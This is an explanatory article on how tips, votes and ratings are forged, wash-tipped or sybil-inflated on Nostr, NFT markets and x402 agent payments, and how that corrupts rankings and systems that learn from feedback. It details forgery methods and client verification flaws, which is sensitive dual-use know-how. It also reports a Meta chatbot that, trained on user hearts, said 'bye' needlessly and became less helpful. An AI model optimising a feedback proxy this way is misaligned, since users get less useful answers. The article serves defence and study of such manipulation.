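# Forged and manipulated engagement signals: fake tips, sybil accounts and wash-tipping in systems that learn from them

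## What tips, votes and ratings tell a learning system

Many online services have no editor to judge what people post, so they count what users do. A tip to an author, an upvote, a heart under a chatbot's answer or a five-star rating is an engagement signal, a recorded act that a system counts as evidence of quality. The counts determine which posts appear at the top of a page, which sellers strangers trust and who gets a share of a reward fund. Some systems also feed them to a learner, which is any algorithm, such as a recommender or a language model in training, that changes its behaviour according to the signals it receives.

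People can fake all of these signals, most easily on an open network, where anyone can create an account without showing who they are. Many of the cases involve Bitcoin tipping. The Lightning Network is a payment layer on top of Bitcoin that moves very small sums quickly and cheaply. On Nostr, an open social network whose users sign their posts with cryptographic keys, a Lightning tip is called a zap. Apps display zaps under the post and, as OpenSats' *Zaps* explains, use them as a social signal, much as other networks use likes.

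### From the tip to the lesson

Stacker News, a discussion forum whose upvotes are Bitcoin payments, publishes enough of its rules for an outsider to follow one tip all the way. A reader clicks the lightning bolt beside a post and sends 100 satoshis, or sats (a sat is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin). According to Stacker News' *Frequently Asked Questions*, in the edition of March 2025, the author gets 70 of them. The forum passes 21 to the founder of the sub-forum and puts 9 into a pool of daily rewards. It also adds the tip to the post's ranking score, to which each tipper contributes

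trust × log₁₀(total sats tipped on that post).

A tip of 10 sats counts as one vote, 100 as two and 1,000 as three, and the forum multiplies each count by its trust in the tipper. The score and the post's age determine where the post appears on the page. Posts placed higher get more readers, some of whom then tip as well.

The post's score is a simple reputation score, a number computed from the signals that an account or item has received. The forum's trust score is more unusual because it depends on the tips an account gives. New accounts start with zero trust, gain it by tipping good posts before others do, and lose it by tipping bad ones. The daily pool pays tippers according to their trust, how much they tipped and how early. The consensus of tips determines which posts count as good or bad, without any outside measure of quality.

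Most reputation systems follow similar steps, which Putra, Dedeoglu and colleagues (2021), in *Blockchain for Trust and Reputation Management in Cyber-physical Systems*, describe as gathering evidence, computing a score, spreading and updating the score, and applying it as a reward or a penalty. The score is often just a sum or an average. They favour keeping the evidence on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter afterwards. The ledger preserves any false tips recorded on it, however, and they concede that a blockchain alone cannot establish trust in the data itself.

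In machine learning, a reward is a number that a learner receives after an action, such as showing a video, ranking a post or answering a question. The learner tries various actions, compares their rewards and shifts towards those that scored higher. Designers use rewards because they cannot define what they want, such as "a useful answer", and they hope the number rises as the answers become more useful. The reward is the only feedback the learner gets. If a bad answer receives fifty hearts, the reward is the same whether fifty people liked it or one person pressed the button from fifty accounts.

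*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, describes two ways to use rewards with a language model, training-based and training-free. In training-based methods, engineers use the reward to adjust the model's parameters, which makes the model more likely to give everybody the kind of answer that was rewarded. In a common training-free method, the model drafts several answers and a scoring program picks the one with the highest predicted reward, without changing the model's parameters. False signals can corrupt the scoring program in either case, but they change the model itself only through training.

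*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a commercial chatbot on user reactions. Users of Meta AI can put a heart on an answer, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. Meta used a million conversations, a tenth of them with hearts, to train a model to predict whether an answer would get one. The prediction then served as a reward in further training of the chatbot, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, and its tone was more cheerful. Its helpfulness score was 16% lower, and it said "bye" in 2.8% of its answers, up from 0.72%, sometimes to users who had shown no sign of leaving. It said "bye" more often because people tend to give a heart as they sign off,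 so messages containing the word were twice as likely as the average message in the training data to have one.

The farewell habit arose without forgery, from the ordinary gap between what users reward and what they want. But Han and colleagues also describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial, and they left adversarial examples in the data, relying on the safety reward to limit the damage. Manipulation is also easier because hearts are rare. At one heart per thousand answers, ten thousand answers on a narrow subject would collect about ten honest hearts, and twenty false ones would outnumber them two to one.

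Human authors also respond to rewards, but it is similarly unclear whether higher rewards improve quality. Solaiman and Robins (2024), in *The Internet of Value*, review two studies of Google Answers, a service that ran from 2002 to 2006 and let people offer $2 to $200 for an answer. One study found that higher prices led to better and longer answers, while the other, a field study, found that they led only to longer ones.

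### Why a tip looks like better evidence than a like

A like costs nothing, so a program can produce thousands of them. Stacker News gives this as its reason for ranking by payments, since sending money costs the sender something and therefore signals that they found the post valuable. Max (2026), a Nostr user, proposes including zaps in that network's trust scores for the same reason, as he considers them harder to fake than follows. Paying for a post does give an observer some reason to think the payer valued it, and a thousand false tips ought to cost a thousand times as much as one.

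The strength of a tip as a signal depends on its size. At a bitcoin price of $100,000, a sat is worth a tenth of a cent, and Solaiman and Robins report that by August 2024 Lightning fees were low enough for people to send fractions of a penny. Low fees make small honest tips practical, but they also make fake ones cheap. Honest tippers still have to decide whether each item is worth paying for, while a script can tip without making that decision. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), earlier schemes for small web payments failed because users found it tiring to decide whether each item was worth a few cents.

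Even a large tip is evidence of quality only if the payment happened, the payer and payee are independent, and the payer was paying for quality. Each kind of manipulation violates one of these conditions.

A ranking program usually reads a message about a payment without handling the money. The public receipts that announce zaps on Nostr are messages of this kind. Such a message is forged if it records a tip that nobody paid or misstates the tip's amount, sender or recipient, and forging one can be as easy as leaving a like.

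In wash-tipping, someone tips between accounts they control, so the payer and the recipient are not independent and the money comes back, minus any fee the platform keeps. Every detail of the record may be true, including that one account paid the other 1,000 sats, but the tip is no longer informative because the tipper gave up nothing beyond the fee. Votes and ratings involve no payment, but they need a different kind of independence, since a hundred ratings represent a hundred opinions only if a hundred people gave them.

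The payer's motive is the hardest condition to check, because a tip between two separate people may still be given for reasons other than quality. Collusion is an agreement between different people to tip or rate each other for gain, whatever the quality of the work. If each returns the other's tip, the scheme costs them almost nothing, as in wash-tipping, though neither has a second account. Farming means producing activity mainly to collect a reward that the system pays for activity. It can be hard to distinguish from honest use. For example, a Stacker News reader who tips early on posts that look likely to become popular, to earn from the daily pool, is doing what the rules pay for. But that tip is a forecast of other people's tips, and it may be poor evidence of what the reader thought of the post.

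Honest tippers meet this condition only in part. Mahsa Paridar, Mina Ameri and Elisabeth Honka studied 22 months of tipping on BoardGameGeek, a board-game site where members tip each other in a site currency with no monetary value. According to *As Tipping Booms Online, How Can Platforms Maximize Their Take?*, UCLA Anderson Review's summary of their 2025 working paper, beliefs about what others usually tip accounted for an estimated 67% of each tip, the quality of the content for about 28% and personal traits for about 5%. These are model estimates from one site, and people may weigh real money differently. If the pattern carries over, the size of a tip mostly reflects local custom. A publicly visible false tip could then both add to the total and change the honest tips that follow, by shifting what readers think is normal.

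### One person, many accounts

A sybil account is one of several accounts that look independent but have one controller. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which credits Brian Zill with suggesting it. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* records an earlier term, "pseudospoofing". Douceur, then at Microsoft Research, was writing about peer-to-peer networks that guard against bad machines by giving the same job to several machines. For example, storing copies of a file under five names on the network gives the file's owner the protection of five copies only if the names belong to five different machines. Douceur therefore distinguishes the entity, the actual participant, from the identity, the name it presents, which is all that others see over a network.

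Without a trusted authority, a participant can show directly that two identities belong to two entities only by setting a task that one entity could not do alone, such as solving two computational puzzles within a short time. Douceur proves four limits on this approach:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. If an old phone must be able to pass the test, a machine a hundred times as powerful can hold a hundred accounts.
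- Unless all identities take the test at the same moment, the number has no limit. The attacker passes once, frees the machine and passes again under a new name.
- Vouching does not repair this. If a newcomer needs q existing members to vouch for it, attackers who hold q accounts can admit as many more as they like.
- If honest members check newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can show a different identity to each group of q members. With 1,000 honest members and q = 10, that makes 100 accepted identities.

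He concludes that sybil attacks remain possible in any large system without a central authority, because nobody can guarantee that all participants have nearly equal resources and that all identities are checked at the same time. The result is stronger because his model favors the defenders, for example by assuming that every message arrives. A system can also depend on an authority without anyone having planned it. One that tells participants apart by internet address, for example, relies on the bodies that allocate addresses. Later researchers found no easy solution. Of the 90 papers that the *Survey* sorts, about half either recommend certification or state the problem without solving it.

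The proofs concern telling accounts apart. How much influence an extra account adds depends on how the system counts. Under Stacker News' formula, 1,000 sats from a single account contribute three votes, while 10 sats from each of a hundred equally trusted accounts contribute a hundred. New accounts start with zero trust, so an attacker must first build it up by tipping successful posts early. Lotusia is a content platform whose users destroy coins to raise a post's rank. Its *Why We Built Our Own Ranking Algorithm* gives a similar calculation for quadratic voting, in which influence grows with the square root of the money. Spreading 100,000 sats over 100 wallets gives ten times the influence of the same sum in one. Lotusia therefore counts only the total sum, so splitting gains nothing, but a rich user's money still counts in full.

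### When manipulation pays

Whatever the method, the attacker faces the same sum. Manipulation pays when

G > A + F + p × L,

where G is the gain, A the cost of the accounts, F the fees, p the chance of detection and L the loss if it happens, such as forfeited rewards or a banned account with years of reputation. Money that returns to the attacker is not a cost. Suppose someone buys 50 accounts for $10, passes $200 between them at a 5% fee, and runs a one-in-five risk of losing accounts worth $100. The bill is $10 + $10 + $20, so the scheme pays if it brings in more than $40.

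When a new account is free, a ban takes away almost nothing, so cheap accounts lower both A and L. Fees can also take less from a manipulator than the stated rate. Stacker News takes 30% of each tip to discourage sybil accounts, but 21 of those 30 percentage points go to the founder of the sub-forum. A founder who tips their own second account there therefore loses only 9% of each tip, plus the rent for the sub-forum.

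Some attackers want income from a reward pool or from a subsidy that matches tips. Their gain comes out of the system's own budget, so the operator can calculate and cap it. Others want visibility for a post, a product or themselves, and the operator can only guess what that attention is worth. Timing matters to these attackers because a ranking that discounts older posts rewards an early burst of signals.

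A third kind of attacker wants to change what the system does for other people, such as which seller a recommender promotes or how a chatbot answers a certain question. This attacker may never collect a payout, since the benefit can lie entirely outside the platform, in a sale or a changed opinion. The benefit can also outlast the false signals if the system has already trained on them. Eliminating the reward pool would drive off people who came for income, but it would not change this attacker's incentive.

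## Forged records of tips that were never paid

The cheapest way to fake a tip is to record one that nobody paid. In some systems this takes almost no forgery, because users tip by typing a number into a reply, regardless of their allowance, or because a registry accepts ratings without proof that the rater paid for anything. Zaps are harder to fake because each one should have a Lightning payment behind it, and Nostr has a public specification for recording that payment and checking the record.

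### From the invoice to the number under the post

The specification is Nostr's *Lightning Zaps*, which developers know as NIP-57. Suppose Alice wants to tip Bob 1,000 sats for a post. She reads Nostr through an app, or client. Bob's profile contains a Lightning address, which points to a server that takes payments for him. Relays, the machines that store and forward Nostr messages, carry the public record. The tip goes through six steps:

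1. Alice's client asks Bob's server how to pay him. The server's reply includes the public key that it uses for signing zap receipts.
2. The client writes a zap request with Bob's public key, the post's identifier and usually the amount. It signs the request with Alice's key and sends it to Bob's server without publishing it.
3. The server checks Alice's signature and returns a Lightning invoice. The invoice includes a hash of her request, a short fingerprint that would come out differently if anyone changed a single character of the request.
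4. Alice's wallet pays the invoice. Nothing about this step appears on Nostr or on the blockchain.
5. Bob's server writes the zap receipt. It copies in the invoice and Alice's whole request, signs the result and publishes it to the relays that the request listed.
6. Other people's clients fetch the receipts for the post, check them and add 1,000 sats to the total underneath.

Lightning invoices carry the payee's signature, as *Toward Active and Passive Confidentiality Attacks On Cryptocurrency Off-Chain Networks* (2020) explains. Bob's side therefore signs both the invoice and the receipt, and Alice signs only the request. Before a client counts the receipt, it should confirm that:

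- the receipt has a valid signature from the key that Bob's server announced;
- the amount on the invoice equals the amount in Alice's request, if she gave one;
- the payment address in the request, if there is one, is Bob's;
- the hash of the request equals the hash in the invoice;
- Alice's signature on the request is valid.

The specification requires clients to compare the signing key and the amount, and recommends comparing the payment address. It says a receipt's hash should match but doesn't list this among the client's checks, and it leaves checking Alice's signature to Bob's server. A careful client checks both the hash and the signature, since a dishonest server may have ignored them.

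The request need not include an amount. If Alice's client leaves it out, nothing she signed limits the figure, so a dishonest server can write another invoice for 1,000,000 sats, with the same hash, and put that one in the receipt. The specification's sample receipt, for 1,000 sats, contains a request without an amount. The server could also issue ten invoices and ten receipts for one request, so a client has to count each request only once.

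### False zaps in Damus and other clients

Clients can also look up the wrong signing key, as Damus, a Nostr client for the iPhone, did. Its developer, William Casarin, also brought zaps to Nostr, according to *Careful, Icarus* (2026). In July 2023 someone forged a zap on one of Casarin's posts, and another developer, benthecarman, reported the flaw. *A few zap forgery issues in Damus* (Casarin, 2023) explains it to the developers of other clients in case they had made the same mistake.

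A receipt for a tipped post has a recipient field and a post field. Damus looked up the recipient's server to find out which server could sign the receipt. An attacker could therefore create an account with its own server and write a receipt that listed that account as the recipient and Casarin's post as the tipped post. The attacker's server would sign the receipt. Damus would confirm that this server could sign for the attacker's account, then display the zap under Casarin's post.

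After the fix, Damus ignores the recipient field on these receipts. It looks up the post's author in its own store and accepts only a receipt from that author's server. Casarin then noticed a similar trick with tips to a profile. A receipt could list the attacker first and the target second, and Damus would check the first but notify the second. His other patch rejects profile tips with more than one recipient and post tips with more than one post. Casarin's own payment server already refused requests with several recipients, but a forger can write a receipt without contacting that server.

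Comparing keys is useful only if the client also verifies the signature, because otherwise anyone can put the right key on a false message. Kimura, Ito and colleagues (2025) tested Nostr software in *Not in The Prophecies* and found clients that skipped this step. They studied 56 specifications and, according to their slides, *Not Sealed* (2025), nine implementations. The University of Osaka's account of the research, *The world's first comprehensive security evaluation of Nostr*, mentions tests on five major clients.

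Two clients, Plebstr and FreeFrom, accepted profiles without verifying who had signed them. An attacker could copy Bob's profile, replace his Bitcoin address with their own and publish the result in his name. Readers who tried to tip Bob would then pay the attacker instead. The profile also specifies which server may sign Bob's receipts, so on these clients the attacker could probably also issue receipts for payments that never happened.

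Damus did verify signatures, but it skipped the check if a message had the same identifier as one it had already verified. The identifier is a hash of the message's contents, and Damus used the one supplied with the message without recomputing it. An attacker could put the identifier of a genuine, verified message on a false one, and Damus would accept the false one unchecked. Kimura and colleagues recommend recomputing the identifier every time. They demonstrated attacks on profiles, posts and private messages. A zap receipt is a signed message of the same form, so the same omissions should let a false receipt through.

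On the *Not in The Prophecies* website, the researchers argue that clients cannot rely on relays to check signatures, because relays are untrusted by design and the Nostr specifications do not guarantee that every relay verifies them. Leaving the checks to relays would spare the phone's battery, but the clients Amethyst and Iris Web verify every message with negligible delay.

FreeFrom released a patch in February 2024, but the same kind of mistake has recurred elsewhere. RustSec's *Verification cache poisoning allows forged Nostr events to bypass signature validation* (2026) describes a software library that recorded each message as verified before verifying it. The library rejected the first copy of a forged message but accepted the second into the application's database, because the message was already recorded as verified. A program that computes reputation scores from such a database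 would inherit the forgery without handling signatures itself. In June 2026 the newsletter Nostr Compass reported that Jumble, another client, had begun to count only receipts that pass cryptographic validation. Until then, attackers could use malformed zap messages to inflate the totals shown under posts.

### Why a perfect client can still be wrong

Better code can stop outsiders from using any of these flaws to forge a zap. But Bob can get a forged zap past even a client with no bugs, because his own server issues the receipts.

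Suppose Bob runs the server and wants his post to show a million sats. He creates an account called Carol, uses it to sign a request for that amount and has his server write the invoice. Nobody pays it, but the server signs a receipt anyway, and every check in the list above succeeds. Bob needs a server and a free account, and forging a million sats costs him no more than forging ten. He also avoids the fees he would incur by really paying himself.

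According to Nostr's specification, a tip receipt is "not a proof of payment", and "all it proves is that some nostr user fetched an invoice". The receipt implies that someone paid, but "it could be a lie given a rogue implementation". OpenSats, which funds Nostr development, nevertheless says in its explainer that the receipt proves payment. Anyone who relies on that explainer to design a ranking will trust the tip totals too much.

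*FEDSTR* (2024), a design for a marketplace where customers pay for AI model training with zaps, repeats the specification's warning. The danger is smaller in this marketplace because the provider who trains the model is also the payee and can check its own wallet before starting work. False receipts fool third parties, including ranking programs, rather than the supposed payee, because third parties have no wallet to check.

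Bob cannot put a stranger's name on a tip, since the request needs that person's signature, but he can use a request that someone signed but never paid. If a well-known user presses the zap button and the payment fails, Bob's server still holds the signed request and can publish a receipt for it.

Bob also needs control of the server. If he uses a wallet company's server, the company would have to lie for him. A ranking program could therefore count only receipts from trusted providers, which would make this forgery much harder. But tips to honest people who run their own servers would no longer count, even though the network's main attraction is that nobody needs permission to take part.

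No outside observer can say how common such forgeries are. *Here is your 87th Nostr Recap (03rd August 2026) my friends!* (2026) repeats a public dashboard's all-time figures of 6.99 million zaps, worth 43.32 bitcoin, from 180,000 senders. Outside observers cannot see Lightning payments, so such figures must come from the receipts. A false receipt for one bitcoin would raise the total by 2.3%, unless the dashboard filters it out.

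### Publishing the preimage

A common proposal is to add a secret from the payment itself. *An empirical study of availability and reliability properties* (2020) describes how Lightning uses this secret, called the preimage. Bob's node picks a random number s and puts its hash in the invoice:

h = SHA-256(s).

It is easy to compute h from s but practically impossible to compute s from h. Alice's payment travels through a chain of intermediate nodes, each of which promises money to the next in exchange for s. When the promise reaches Bob's node, the node reveals s to collect the money. Each intermediate node then uses s to collect from the node before it, until s reaches Alice's wallet. Alice did not know s before she paid, so having it is good evidence for her that Bob's node accepted the payment.

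The zap specification allows a server to include the preimage s in the receipt, and any client can check that its hash matches the invoice. This gives a stranger no evidence of payment, because Bob's node chose s before anyone paid, and Bob can publish it whether or not the invoice was paid. The specification itself says that the preimage "isn't really a payment proof".

Having the tipper publish the preimage s would not prevent forgery. An honest tipper can get s only by paying, but Bob can give it to Carol, the account he invented, and she can publish it. The intermediate nodes also learn s, so knowing it does not identify the payer. The preimage is useful evidence when the payer and recipient have opposed interests. If Bob's server takes Alice's money and never publishes a receipt, she can support her claim with the signed invoice and s. In a forgery, both parties want the observer to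 believe in the payment, so they can share s.

### Payments that strangers can look up

One way to avoid relying on the server is to make the payment itself public. In 2026 the Nostr client Ditto introduced on-chain zaps, which go over the Bitcoin blockchain instead of Lightning. Gleason explains in *Onchain Zaps in Ditto* that the client uses each person's Nostr key as a Bitcoin address, so anyone who knows Bob's key can see what payments arrived without going through his server. Bob cannot invent a payment without altering the blockchain.

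This establishes whether a payment happened and how large it was, but only partly establishes who sent it. If the money comes from Alice's own Nostr address, only the holder of her key could have sent it. If it comes from another address, her name on the tip is an unverified claim. A plain Bitcoin transfer also doesn't identify a post, so an app needs a further message to connect the two, and it must prevent anyone from using one transfer to support tips on several posts.

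Gleason reports a fee of $0.24 per transaction when the network was uncongested, and puts the average zap over most of Nostr's history at about $0.02, a twelfth of the fee. He replies that two-cent tips are of little use and that people should send amounts worth having. The fee is only 0.24% of a $100 tip, but a ranking that learns from many small tips would lose most of them. Fees also deter false tips unevenly. A thousand two-cent payments would cost a manipulator $240 in fees, while one payment of $1,000 to a second account would cost 24 cents.

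The loss of privacy is more serious. *Careful, Icarus* argues that with Lightning, a tip may be public while the recipient's balance, past income and later spending stay private. On the blockchain, all of these are visible and linked to the recipient's social media identity. The essay imagines a criminal who sends a small tip to every Nostr user and waits for someone to combine it with their savings. The criminal then knows how much that person owns, and the person's posts may give away where they live. Recipients cannot refuse such tips, because their address is derived from a key they have already published. Gleason answers that nobody has to use the feature and that public addresses let supporters fund dissidents, though he notes that Russia is still prosecuting donors to Alexei Navalny's organization.

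Both sides have discussed silent payments as a compromise. The sender uses the recipient's public key to compute a fresh address that only the recipient can recognise. The recipient's wallet has to search the blockchain for the money, which is slow. Public scanners cannot index the payments, which protects the recipient but also prevents strangers from checking the tip. *Careful, Icarus* adds that an app could not display the exact amount either, because an observer could search the blockchain for a transaction of that size.

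### Ecash

Ecash zaps, or nutzaps, avoid the blockchain. Ecash consists of digital tokens issued by a mint, which takes in bitcoin and later redeems the tokens. The idea of using ecash for zaps came from calle, the developer of the ecash system Cashu. Nostr's specification, *Nutzaps*, or NIP-61, describes a system in which "the payment itself is the receipt". Bob publishes a list of mints he trusts and a public key for receiving tokens. Alice gets a token from one of those mints, locks it to Bob's key and publishes it on Nostr with her signature. Bob's client later swaps the token for a new one.

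A stranger can check that Bob has published such a list, that the token's mint is on it and that the lock matches his key. The last check, that the mint signed the token, uses a mathematical proof called a DLEQ proof. Cashu's *NUT-12* explains that without this proof, only the mint could confirm its own signature, because doing so requires its private key. The proof shows that the signature was made with the private key that matches the mint's published key, without revealing that private key. An observer who already has the mint's public keys and Bob's list can make all of these checks offline.

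This is better evidence than a zap receipt from Bob's server if the mint is independent of him. But Bob chooses the list of mints, and the checks don't stop him from including one he runs himself. His mint could sign tokens that have no bitcoin behind them but still pass every check. A ranking program would again need its own list of trusted issuers.

Tokens are also easy to copy. A token's signature stays valid after the token is spent, so Bob could redeem an old one and then post it again as a tip from Carol. A third person could copy Alice's token from the relay and claim the tip. Cashu's specifications define a separate procedure for checking whether a token is spent, which requires querying the mint. The result doesn't show whether a tip was genuine, because a genuine tip's token is also spent once Bob collects it. A client should count each token only once and must still work out who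 published it first.

Ecash avoids a blockchain fee on each tip, though Cashu's rules let mints charge their own fees. It exposes less than an on-chain zap because Bob's balance and later purchases are not public. The mint can still link his redemptions to him because the lock uses a key he has published. Alice and Bob also depend on the mint to honor the token. The mint enforces the lock as well, according to No BS Bitcoin's *Cashu Nutshell v0.14.0*.

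The table compares what each record proves to a stranger. The last column has the same entry in every row because none of these records can rule out wash-tipping.

| Record | That someone paid | Amount | Sender | That the sender is independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zap receipt, unchecked | No | No | No | No |
| Zap receipt that passes every check | Only if the recipient's server is honest | Only if the server is honest | That the account signed a request, which it may never have paid | No |
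| Zap receipt with preimage | Only if the server is honest | Only if the server is honest | That the account signed a request, which it may never have paid | No |
| On-chain zap to a public address | Yes | Yes | Only if the money came from the sender's own Nostr address | No |
| Silent payment | No | No | No | No |
| Ecash zap that passes the offline checks | Only if the mint is honest and the token is not a copy | The token's face value, on the same conditions | That the account published the token, which it may have copied | No |

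## Tips that people pay to themselves

Bob can wash-tip by sending himself real money from a second account he controls. Checks for forged records cannot expose this, because the payment is real. The main limit on wash-tipping is its cost, which depends on the fees and on how many times he can reuse the same money.

### When a self-paid tip makes a profit

Suppose Bob tips himself *a* dollars. The platform keeps a fraction *f* of the tip, the transfer has a fixed cost *c*, such as a network fee, and every dollar of tips earns him a reward *r*. He gains *ra* and loses *fa* + *c*, so the tip makes a profit when

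r > f + c/a.

When Bob tips himself, he gets the tip back and loses only the percentage fee and the fixed cost. He profits if the reward is larger than those two combined. This is the earlier condition for profitable manipulation, simplified by assuming that accounts are free and nobody gets caught. With a 1% fee and a fixed cost of one cent per tip, Bob loses 11% of a ten-cent tip, 2% of a $1 tip and 1.01% of a $100 tip. A reward of five cents per dollar tipped would make the $1 and $100 tips profitable, but not the ten-cent one.

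Fees also limit how much tipping Bob can show with a given sum. If he starts with $100 and passes all of it back and forth at a 1% fee, the first tip is $100, the second $99 and the third $98.01. The total approaches

100 + 99 + 98.01 + … = 100 / 0.01 = $10,000

but never exceeds it. After 230 tips he has shown about $9,000 and has about $10 left. With no fee there is no limit, and a script could turn the same $100 into $100 million of tips by sending it a million times.

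The best size for a fake tip depends on whether the system adds up the money or counts the tips. If it adds up the money, Bob does best with large tips, because the fixed cost is a tiny share of each. If it counts tips, he does best making them as small as he can. At a fixed cost of a tenth of a cent per tip and no proportional fee, $100 pays for 100,000 of them. Traders in digital collectibles have faked volume with a few enormous payments, while wallets on a payment system for AI agents have produced millions of tiny ones.

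### Markets that paid people to trade

NFTs are blockchain tokens that each represent a unique item, such as a digital picture. Every day, LooksRare, an NFT market on the Ethereum blockchain, divided a set number of its own LOOKS tokens among its users in proportion to how much they had traded, so anyone could get a larger share by selling an NFT to themselves. *The Dark Side of NFTs* (2023) dates the peak of NFT wash trading to 11 January 2022, one day after LooksRare opened.

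If the day's tokens are worth *T* dollars and the whole market trades *V* dollars, each dollar of trading earns r = T/V. Wash traders reduce their own reward rate because their trades increase *V*. Ignoring fixed costs, wash trading stays profitable until *r* falls to the fee *f*, when V = T/f. At LooksRare's 2% fee, a pool worth $10 million a day would keep wash trading profitable until daily volume reached $500 million, all of which could be fake. X2Y2, a rival market that also paid rewards, charged only 0.5%, according to *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (2024). At that fee, the limit for a pool of the same value would be $2 billion.

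In *A Game of NFTs*, La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2022) searched Ethereum's records up to 18 January 2022 for NFTs that had passed around a loop of accounts. A loop alone was weak evidence of wash trading. They found loops for 905,562 NFTs, but only 13,156 remained after they removed exchanges, automated contracts and loops in which nobody paid anything. They then looked for signs that the accounts worked together, such as money from a common source, proceeds that ended up in one account, or trades in which nobody gained or lost money apart from network fees.

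Of the 12,413 confirmed wash-trading schemes, only 534 were on LooksRare, which had been open for about eight days, but those 534 involved 97% of the money. Wash trades made up 84.79% of all trading on LooksRare.

In one scheme, two accounts sold each other the same NFT eight times in less than an hour. The sales totaled 5,734 ether, Ethereum's currency, or about $19.3 million. The accounts paid about $388,000 in LooksRare and network fees and collected LOOKS tokens worth $1.49 million, for a net gain of $1.10 million. In the cost model, *r* was 7.7%, *f* was 2% and the network fees added only 0.006%.

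Of the 457 schemes on LooksRare whose accounts claimed their tokens, 365 made a profit, averaging just over $1 million. The other 92 lost an average of $3,374. A scheme could fail if the token's price suddenly dropped or heavy trading that day diluted the reward.

These profit estimates may be too high, because La Morgia and colleagues credited each scheme with the first reward claim its accounts made afterwards, which could include rewards for other trades. On Rarible, a smaller market with rewards, the average successful scheme appears to have gained $31,226, more than the value of the 3.54 ether it traded.

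Wash traders who hoped to attract a buyer did worse than those who collected trading rewards. On three markets without such rewards, they sold 4,126 wash-traded NFTs to outsiders and made a profit after fees on only 50.4% of them. These traders had to persuade a buyer with false activity, whereas rewards are paid out under a published formula.

Traders did not need much capital either. Some lending services on Ethereum offer flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. A trader could borrow the price of an NFT, sell the NFT from one of their accounts to another and repay the loan, paying only the fees with their own money.

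LooksRare raised its fees and limited its daily rewards, but *Non-fungible token transactions* (2022) reports that many traders continued to exploit the system. The tracking company CryptoSlam put wash trades at $18 billion, about 95% of all trading on LooksRare (Fortune, April 2022). OpenSea, the largest market, charged a 2.5% fee, little higher than LooksRare's, but paid no trading reward. La Morgia and colleagues classed only 0.49% of OpenSea's volume as wash trading.

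### Payments between AI agents

LooksRare told its users how much they would earn per dollar of trading. On many other systems, the reward for false payments is a higher ranking. One such system is x402, a protocol that lets AI agents and other programs pay for online services. A program requests something from a server, such as a weather report, and the server replies with a price. The program then repeats its request with a signed authorisation to transfer USDC, a digital token worth a dollar. A company called a facilitator submits the transfer to a blockchain and pays the network fee (gas).

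Ranking programs treat these purchases like tips, as evidence that someone valued the service. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, runs both the largest facilitator and the Bazaar, a catalog of x402 services that AI agents can search. According to Coinbase's *Discover services (Bazaar)*, the search ranks services partly by how many calls and different payers they have had recently. A service enters the catalog after one settled payment and drops out if it goes 30 days without another, according to Coinbase's *Get discovered (Bazaar)*. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025) proposes a ranking that treats each payment as an endorsement weighted by the payer's reputation.

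A seller could meet the Bazaar's conditions by paying themselves. According to Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator*, the first 1,000 transactions a month are free and each one after that costs a tenth of a cent. A seller with 1,000 wallets could show 1,000 payments from 1,000 different payers every month without paying the facilitator anything. This would not guarantee a high position, because Coinbase also considers how well the seller describes the service and limits the number of results from any one domain.

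Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined x402 payments from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. On Base, the busier of the two blockchains they studied, they counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer authorised in this way, so it treats its count of x402 payments as an upper bound. Ling and colleagues counted only transfers that went through one of 30 known facilitators. This filter removed less than 3% of the transfers but 94% of the money, which suggests that a few large, unrelated transfers can make up most of the value in a looser estimate.

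### Why the usual signs fail

Ling and colleagues argue that honest users of x402 behave like machines, pay round amounts and get their money from the same source. Investigators often look for each of these as a sign of wash trading.

An AI agent is a machine, so constant activity and regular timing are normal. If a service charges a tenth of a cent per call, an honest agent that calls it 10,000 times will make 10,000 identical payments. Shared funding is also common, because some companies hold wallets for their customers' agents and fill all of them from one treasury. From the outside, this looks just like one person funding a set of fake customers. NFT investigators could also look for suspicious prices, but most x402 payments are plain transfers with no market price to compare them with.

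In the study, activity on only one day was a poor sign that a wallet was part of a circular payment scheme. Only about 2% of payers in the fictitious tier, where the money provably went in a circle, were active on a single day, compared with 73% of all payers. Whoever ran the circular payments had kept the same wallets going for months.

Timing still helps somewhat to distinguish fake payers from real ones. Most payers of services in the Bazaar were busier at certain hours of the day, whereas payers in the fictitious tier paid at an almost constant rate day and night. Given one payer from each group, a program that used only this daily pattern would tell them apart about 85% of the time. However, the Bazaar's payers are only a stand-in for honest customers, and an honest agent on a fixed schedule could look exactly like a wash-trading script.

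### Following the money out of the cluster

Ling and colleagues mainly use a test they call value closure, which checks whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's group of wallets.

Suppose Dana puts $100 into a treasury wallet and passes $10 to each of ten other wallets. Each of the ten makes 1,000 one-cent payments to her data service, which then sends the $100 back to the treasury. The blockchain shows 10,000 purchases by ten customers, yet no money has left Dana's control. An honest company could fund ten agents the same way and have them make the same payments at the same times, but if they were buying from an independent seller, it would keep the $100.

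To apply the test, the researchers mapped three kinds of transfer: the x402 payments, the earlier transfers that funded the payers, and the later transfers that moved money out of the sellers' wallets. They then clustered wallets that paid the same seller and had received their money from the same dedicated source, or whose addresses shared an ending too unusual to be a coincidence. Exchanges did not count as dedicated sources, because counting them would have put all of an exchange's customers in one cluster. Finally, they sorted every payment into one of three tiers.

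| Tier | Where the payment went | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | Back to the same wallet, or around a cluster that no money left | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | To another wallet in the payer's cluster, which was not fully closed | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | To a wallet with no identified link to the payer | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

Almost all of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025. The three wallets stopped within two seconds of each other. The rest of the payments came from other wallets that paid themselves and from four closed clusters, whose sellers' wallets sent nothing to anyone outside their cluster.

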